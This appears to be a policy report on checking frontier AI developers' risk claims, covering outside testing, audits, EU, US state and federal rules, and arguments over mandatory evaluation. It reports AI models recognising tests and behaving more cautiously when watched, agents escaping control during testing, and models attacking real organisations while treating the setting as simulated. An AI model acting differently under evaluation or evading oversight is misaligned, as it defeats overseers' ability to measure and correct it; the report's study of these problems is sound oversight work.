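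xAI had set itself an unusually clear limit. It would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing the limit, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, so a result of 49% does not show that the model is really under the limit. It also doesn't show that xAI trained the model to scrape through. Running it on new questions of the same kind would be a good way to find out.

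Most of these accusations come from one organisation, which looks for broken promises and so can be expected to report them. The facts, such as the missing tiers and xAI's scores, are mostly easy to check. Whether they amount to violations depends on wording the companies wrote themselves, and no independent body settles such disputes before a release.

A court may now decide whether OpenAI tested its models as strictly as it told the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing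 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said that it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Soon after the attack, OpenAI wrote that it needed better monitoring of internal tests, according to KQED.

### When the system recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI system may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If it then behaves differently when tested, its developer can report a wrong result in good faith.

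In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about where a record came from. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guessed would score 0.5, and one that separated the two perfectly would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

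These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of ordinary behaviour, because the researchers asked the models directly, and the question might never come up while a model is working on a task. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of each of six models. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator no longer considered its own results reliable. Such remarks can become more common during training, and Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

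None of this shows that a model intends to deceive anyone. A model can recognise a test without cheating in it, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models act on what they recognise. Other researchers have altered the internal signals connected with recognition and seen safety-related behaviour change, so recognition can affect behaviour. A model may behave better because it has learned what testers want, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation matters. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations while writing that everything around them was simulated.

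If L-5 behaves better when it suspects a test, the tester's estimate of the damage may be too low. Suppose, in the invented case, that L-5 wrote something about a possible test in 20 of the 100 attacks on its safeguards. The safeguards failed in one of those 20 attacks and in 14 of the other 80 (17.5%). If the 17.5% rate is closer to real use, the added damage is $28 million a year instead of $24 million. However, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in that direction about one time in seven. The gap could also arise because clumsy attacks may both look like tests and be easy to refuse. The tester should report both figures and treat the difference as a warning.

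A developer is complying only for show, rather than making an honest error, if it knows that its model often recognises tests but still presents good behaviour in them as proof of good behaviour everywhere. Publishing the model's test-awareness scores beside its safety results is a way to be open about this weakness, which nobody has solved.

### Auditing procedures or testing outcomes

A common remedy for broken commitments is to have an outsider check whether the company kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this check, a compliance review, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable.

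People tend to work better when they expect a compliance review, and employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from their managers. A review would probably have settled whether OpenAI's staff assigned the missing tiers internally. Reviews also benefit competitors, because a company is more likely to cut corners if it believes its rivals are doing so.

Homewood and colleagues also describe how a review can wrongly pass a company. Reviewers want to keep large clients. Employees may fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or want to protect the value of their shares. If the commitments are vague enough, almost any behaviour satisfies them and the review becomes a box-ticking exercise. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions as an example of wording that a reviewer can't check. They suggest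 naming the conditions under which Anthropic must seek that input.

A company could easily use the least demanding version of the outlined review for show. A large accounting firm with little knowledge of frontier AI would look at documents describing how the company governs itself. The company would announce only that a review had taken place, and would not delay anything because of the result. In the fullest version, the accountants work with AI experts every year, also examine internal and technical records, and publish a summary, and the company holds off on certain actions until it complies in key areas. An audit duty like the one in Illinois could lead to either version, depending on what the auditor has to examine.

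An outcome test, such as the one for L-5, doesn't depend on the quality of the developer's rules. Even if Larkfield followed a worthless framework perfectly, the tester would still find that the safeguards fail in 15% of attacks. This makes outcome tests a better remedy for performative compliance than audits. But they can miss problems that an audit can catch, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors. Their estimates are often too uncertain to support a conclusion, as L-5's was before release, and developers can prepare for outcome tests too.

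The outcome test and the audit work best in sequence, with the test first. If the test results contradict a declaration, auditors can look for the reason, such as a skipped check or a warning that somebody overruled. If the test finds nothing wrong, a cheaper audit may be enough until the system changes.

### Making a show harder to keep up

Unannounced tests are the closest equivalent to the road measurements that caught Volkswagen. Suppose the L-5 tester makes 100 attacks from accounts Larkfield knows about and 100 from accounts it doesn't, and the safeguards fail against 5 of the first group and 15 of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so the tester would have good reason to ask whether Larkfield treats known testers differently. The method works only on products the public can use. The developer may also mistake the tester for a real criminal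 and suspend the accounts, which is a good result for the safeguards but ends the test. A tester without legal protection might break the developer's terms of use.

Reserved scenarios, which the developer has not seen, can reveal whether a system was trained to pass known tests. If L-5 refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in published scenarios but only 80% of those in new ones, Larkfield has probably taught it the examples rather than the principle. However, the new scenarios may just be harder. To rule this out, the tester can write all the scenarios together and choose at random which to publish. Each reserved scenario becomes much less useful once the developer has seen it.

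Checks after release can detect changes made to a system since it was tested. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. A tester can rerun a small fixed set of tasks every week through ordinary accounts, at little cost, and look for sudden changes in the results. But by then people are using the system, and any harm has begun. A changed result also doesn't show what the company changed or why.

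Whistleblowers can report what no test would find, including intent, though not an honest error that nobody has noticed. They are especially valuable when a company withholds records. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI did this by answering subpoenas largely with material that was already public. Legal protection against dismissal helps, but it doesn't replace the shares or the career that an employee may lose. Company policies can also be better on paper than in practice. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

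Penalties for false declarations work only if they are large compared with what a company gains by the falsehood. Roughly, a penalty deters when

penalty × chance of being caught > gain

California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue is nearly $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. If Larkfield stood to gain $5 million by releasing L-5 a month early on a false declaration, and had a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make the false declaration unprofitable on average.

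Heavy penalties make it safest for developers to declare as little as possible. Larkfield could replace its $20 million limit with the word "low", or raise the limit to $200 million and be certain of meeting it. A regulator can forbid the first by requiring numbers, and an inflated limit at least gives customers and insurers a warning. It would also help to reserve heavy penalties for developers that knew their declaration was false or took no reasonable steps to check it. Developers that promptly corrected honest mistakes would then have little to fear and more reason to look for others.

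## What laws and proposals require as of December 2026

If Larkfield, the invented developer, declared in December 2026 that L-5 would add at most $20 million a year to ransomware losses, no law in force would routinely require an outsider to test that figure. Existing laws mainly require large developers to write down how they manage severe risks. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, although the US federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

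The table compares the main laws and agreements on four questions. Proposed laws follow later, since Congress has passed none of them.

| Law or agreement | Must the developer declare risks? | Must an outsider test the system? | Must anyone compare the two? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that sign its Code of Practice | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, with two exemptions | No | Yes, the European Commission |
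| California's SB 53 | Yes, publicly | No | No, but false statements are illegal | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, publicly | No | No | No |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, mostly from January 2028 | Yes, publicly | No, only a compliance audit | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 and federal testing agreements | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | Not formally |
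| White House accord | No | No, only a voluntary audit of controls | No | No |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce their "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

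The Code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the set of rules closest to the procedure the tester used on L-5. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, they write scenarios, test the AI model, build a risk model from the scenarios, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

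The one-sentence rule on scenarios requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail. Larkfield could leave out bulk email and argue that this was appropriate. The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the criminals in the scenario could, and some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected dangers.

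Under the Code, a developer may estimate a risk in percentages and amounts in euros, but it may also rate the risk "moderate", or combine "unlikely" with "high" impact. The Code therefore allows claims that a tester would have to record as untestable.

Each signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its own criteria. For the four main risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. A signatory whose model reaches the top tier can meet this requirement by adding a higher one. The Code also requires a safety margin, in case tests are weak or people get round the safeguards. If the signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold the model back until it has reduced the risk.

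The developer explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Several of the required contents would help a tester:

- the reasons for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of the risk modelling and of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
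- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out
- any available reports by outside evaluators, and an explanation of whether their input affected the decision

The conditions under which the reasons would fail resemble the "defeaters" that Bloomfield and Rushby want in a safety case. The AI Office receives the whole report, except what national security law protects. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer normally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

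Besides doing its own tests, a signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators who do not depend on it financially or operationally. It must give them adequate time and adequate access, which may include access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A trial like the invented one on L-5, with its 120 teams, could need more. If the tester could host ten teams at a time, for a working week each, the trial alone would take twelve weeks, or 60 business days.

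A developer can skip the outside test if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one that has already been through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must have no reason to foresee a materially different scenario for the new model. The new model must also have no known differences that would materially increase the risk, and it must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, except for minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A developer's most capable new model will usually score higher than its predecessors, so this exemption should mostly apply to smaller models. However, the Code doesn't clearly rule out using an exempted model as the reference for the next one, so several small increases in ability might add up to a large one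 without any outside test.

The other exemption covers a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer has to search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer may skip the outside test but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable while so few people can do these evaluations. However, the developer writes the call, and an awkward start date or a harsh confidentiality agreement could put off every good candidate. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was serious, largely from the developer's own account.

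After release, signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is "similarly safe". They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These requirements apply only to models on the market, so they would not lift a ban like the one OpenAI placed on Transluce's findings about internal models.

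Nobody has to compare an evaluator's result with the developer's estimate. If Larkfield signed the Code and had L-5 tested, the AI Office could receive the company's declared limit and the tester's estimate. It could then compare them, but the Code has no rule about what should happen after the comparison.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. They can submit the model report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if they supply a shorter version at once and the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith. The AI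 Office will therefore usually examine a model after people have started using it.

The AI Office also needs enough experts. The independent experts who led the drafting recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people and copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruits faster and pays more than governments usually do. They had assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

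### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", whose reasoning Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies get powers to check developers' claims. One purpose is to gather evidence for later laws, because lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people unprotected if they wait.

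California's law so far relies more on trust than on verification. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that and still comply. Ziosi acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and calls the law a first step.

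SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is its most useful provision for scenario testers. A test that contradicted a developer's declaration could be evidence of a violation. However, the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer could say that it had believed its own estimate. This defence would be much weaker if a tester had sent the developer a contrary result before the release, so testers should keep dated records of what they tell developers.

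Larkfield's ransomware claim would fall outside all three state laws, even if the company were large enough for them to apply. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident; New York sets the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100. An L-5 attack costs an average of $2 million, so it would take 500 attacks in one incident to reach $1 billion.

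The definitions also apply only when the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. In the L-5 scenario, however, the criminals direct the attacks themselves. The EU's definition of cyber risk includes making attacks much easier for malicious actors, so Larkfield's claim might come under the Code, but only if it counted as part of a large-scale risk.

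California, New York and Illinois set the same basic size thresholds of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model, ten times the EU's figure, and more than $500 million in annual revenue for the developer. New York's RAISE Act adds a third threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs for the model. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

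Illinois is the only state that requires an outside check. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The legislature passed the act in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

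The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal compliance controls work. The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially" complied, explain each failure and recommend improvements. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and publish a redacted copy.

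This is a compliance audit, and it does not require the auditor to run scenarios on the system or estimate harm. In the invented case of L-4, where Larkfield followed its framework but understated the damage, an Illinois auditor could have found nothing wrong. The Act does require developers to cover outside evaluations in their frameworks and to follow those frameworks, so an auditor could check that any scenario tests a developer promised there took place. But a developer can avoid this check by promising less, as Anthropic did in the thinner document it wrote for California.

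The developer also chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Illinois can charge large developers a shared fee, but it pays for administering the Act, not for the audits.

Penalties in Illinois are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the maximum for a single violation would be less than the $5 million that Larkfield, in the invented example, stood to gain from an early release. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the state cannot use the Act to block a release. California's lawsuit against OpenAI asks for an injunction, but under more general laws.

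### Federal tests by agreement

In the United States, the government institute CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that these tests focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons.

President Trump built on this in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House and other agencies to develop secret tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1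 August 2026 as the deadline for setting up the tests and the voluntary framework.

The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement under this part of the order. In practice the government may have more influence than that clause suggests, because companies that want government contracts, or need officials' goodwill on other matters, may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say one proposed licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

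The federal tests measure a hazard, namely what a model can do. The government compares the result with its own secret threshold, but has no duty to compare it with the developer's declaration or to estimate the harm.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The added assessors would give a second opinion while keeping weapons-related details secret, though the extra step would take time.

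On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

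The companies agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for the controls, and they aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

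The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are meant to check exist. That could be useful if the companies let them criticise the drafts. But an auditor that helps write a standard and then checks compliance with it is partly reviewing its own work. As in Illinois, the accord covers a company's controls, so a company could satisfy it without any outsider running a scenario on its models.

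### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI in front of it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test | What standard would apply | How the government could stop a release |
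|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | It could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release | It could withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model |

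All three proposals would go further than current US law by combining tests with a power to act on the results. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer that honestly declared an enormous risk could still fail the government's standard. The Act's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, which might have mattered in the Hugging Face case.

The regulator would later have to settle details that determine whether any of these tests would resemble the one on L-5. It could accept a score on a hacking benchmark or require scenarios and an estimate of harm. A law that only required "evaluation" would allow either.

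The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years and created a voluntary federal testing programme. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws. On 23 July, Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first version of FRONTIER, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system of model reports, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size. One aim was to replace a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version drops that aim, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

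The proposals differ most clearly in their choice of tester. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, supported the first FRONTIER Act because it would build "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. Competing verifiers might improve their methods faster than a government office would. They might also compete by being lenient, unless the regulator assigned them to developers or checked their results.

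The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the same choice in commenting on a blueprint under which private assessors would do the testing and CAISI would control a gate before release. It suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It also warned that the gate's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. SAFE's testing would likewise depend on its evaluators' capacity to keep up.

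SAFE has two further provisions that the other proposals lack. The first would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The second would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability would give developers a financial reason to commission honest tests, but also a reason to avoid putting damaging estimates in writing.

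Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028, six months after the first Illinois audits. Developers released several generations of models in the 18 months before December 2026, so the rules might first apply to systems very different from those that prompted them.

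AI companies have at times asked for strong rules. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. In early December 2026, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Neither statement amounts to accepting a specific test with a specific consequence for failing it.

SAFE is the only proposal with formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again in the next Congress.

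## Arguments for and against making the tests mandatory

Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI systems. Such a law could require anything from a paperwork check to the full procedure that the invented tester used on L-5. Most of the debate is about outside testing in general. Hardly anyone has argued for or against requiring a comparison of the tester's estimate of harm with the developer's, but the same arguments apply, some more strongly.

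According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but that requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, while Illinois kept its audit requirement.

Specialists surveyed in 2024 were more favourable. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the risk, that third-party audits before deployment would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. Only sharing information about incidents and security drew clearly more agreement, at 70% to 91%.

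These figures are dated, because the experts answered before anyone had embedded evaluators in a company or seen models under test attack real organisations. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, and three of the survey's six authors belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The survey also assumed that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Opponents of a mandate mostly doubt that this would happen, so they could accept the survey's results and still oppose the law.

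### The case for a duty

The simplest argument for mandatory tests is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of a product it wants to sell. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the Code of Practice's working group on reducing technical risks, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still depend on the company's own tests or on vendors it picked.

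Developers can answer that they already let outsiders assess their systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reports that its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and access has improved a good deal since then. But the developer decides what is appropriate. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, adds that a company can withdraw from a voluntary system at any time. A developer with something to hide is also the least likely to invite outside assessment, so good results from volunteers provide little evidence about the others.

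A second argument for mandatory testing is that careful testing takes time, and a rival that skips it can release first. In the invented case, Larkfield gains $5 million for each month earlier that it releases L-5, so a twelve-week trial costs it nearly $14 million, and more if customers who leave during the delay never come back. If a law made every developer wait, the order of releases would stay roughly the same and the careful company would lose much less.

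Companies might solve this problem among themselves, but a testing body without a law behind it could lose a member as soon as that member thought it was falling behind. In September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea in a July essay. He wanted something like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. However, US law obliges nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA.

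Outsiders also can't see much of what developers know. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*. No customer could discover that. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks even a million documents would be useless to an auditor who couldn't talk to the staff. Krywko quotes Chiodo in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

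This argument supports a duty to give access at least as strongly as a duty to test. A law could require access and protect whistleblowers without prescribing any scenarios. But access alone wouldn't have revealed that L-5's safeguards fail in 15% of attacks, because nobody at Larkfield knew this and finding it out required trying the attacks.

Common tests would make systems easier to compare. The White House accord commits companies to outside audits without defining who is qualified or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and buyers wouldn't know how much to trust either. (Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it would profit from stricter rules, but the gap in the accord is real.)

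Before a mandate could produce comparable results, regulators would need a standard form for the declarations that requires companies to state the harm, the baseline and the conditions of use. If Larkfield declares a limit of $20 million and a competitor declares that its risk is "low", even identical tests can't show which company was more honest. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The obligations it had in mind included comparable reports.

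Supporters often compare AI systems to other products. Sexton lists cars, medicines and nuclear technology as things the United States vets before they reach the public. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, prefers the comparison with drug trials. Both analogies are imperfect. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards, and the government mostly tests cars that are already on sale. Drug companies run or pay for their own trials, and the regulator reviews the results. A drug trial also measures an effect on patients with a particular disease, while the damage L-5 does depends on what criminals decide to do with it. The analogy with medicines does support the principle that a company selling something dangerous should have to produce evidence of its safety before the sale, but it doesn't establish that an outsider must do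 the testing.

Sexton argues that the US government already blocks models, but without a procedure. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed.

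If officials can control AI systems anyway, the practical choice is whether they improvise or follow written rules. Sexton concedes that a hostile government could abuse written rules too. But a developer could at least show a court that its system had met the published standard, which Anthropic had no way to do in June.

### The case against

#### Immature methods and false assurance

The most serious objection is that the tests aren't good enough yet, so a pass would make people feel safer than they are. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Fathom advocates outside verification, but its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* notes that typical tests use a handful of prompts, though real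 failures may appear only after hundreds of exchanges, and that evaluators tend to look for harms they already know how to measure.

A model may also treat an official tester differently from a customer. In August, the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

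Whether a weak test is worse than none depends on how people react to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that wary customers, insurers and officials now stop 30% of dangerous systems before they do much harm. Then a mandatory test arrives, everyone relaxes, and those other precautions stop only 10% of the dangerous systems that pass. If the test catches a share *q* of dangerous systems, the total share stopped is:

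q + (1 − q) × 0.10

Mandatory testing could make the public less safe if it leads to complacency about other safeguards. Suppose those safeguards catch 30% of dangerous failures without a mandatory test but only 10% with one, and that the test catches failures independently of them. A test that caught 40% of failures would raise the total caught from 30% to 46%, but one that caught 15% would lower it to 23.5%. The test would have to catch about 22% to make up for the complacency it causes.

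Lawmakers can strengthen the case for a mandatory test by improving the test or by discouraging complacency. Desai wants every report to state what the assessor examined and what it left out. A regulator could also ban the word "safe" and allow only dated verdicts such as "not contradicted". Supporters also argue that if outsiders' methods are too immature to support a conclusion, so are the developer's, and the developer is relying on them to release the system. That is a good argument for requiring the test but a poor one for treating a pass as conclusive. Journalists and politicians will be tempted to report a pass that way regardless of its stated limits.

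#### Too few testers

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, has a budget of $15 million, but Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

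The shortage of testers depends heavily on how much testing the law requires. If five developers each released four major systems a year, and a team of ten spent twelve weeks testing one claim about each system, the work would take roughly 2,400 person-weeks a year, or about 52 full-time people. A country could probably find that many. If the law covered ten claims per system, the country would need more than 500 people with skills that AI companies pay very well for.

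A mandate would attract people to the work. The think tank interface proposes that the EU and its member states use grants and competitions to build a market of assessors, and that they expand government testing. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) makes seven recommendations for making the emerging field more established. None of this would produce experienced testers by next year. A law could allow for the shortage by starting with one or two of the most serious claims and adding others as the field grew. If it covered everything at once, developers would have to hire less qualified testers.

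#### Delay, cost and foreign rivals

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepts some review of new models but wants it to take "a few days or a few weeks", and warns that "a bloated bureaucracy" would hurt America's chances in the AI race (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). Regulators can be slow, and even Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which did not approve a sunscreen ingredient until June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it.

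For a large developer, the cost of testing matters less than the time it takes. The L-5 trial used 360 people for 40 hours each. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that would cost $720,000, or about 0.14% of the $500 million in revenue at which the state laws begin to apply. A start-up might not be able to afford it, and the Center for Democracy & Technology warns of "regulatory moats" that protect big companies from new competitors. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers.

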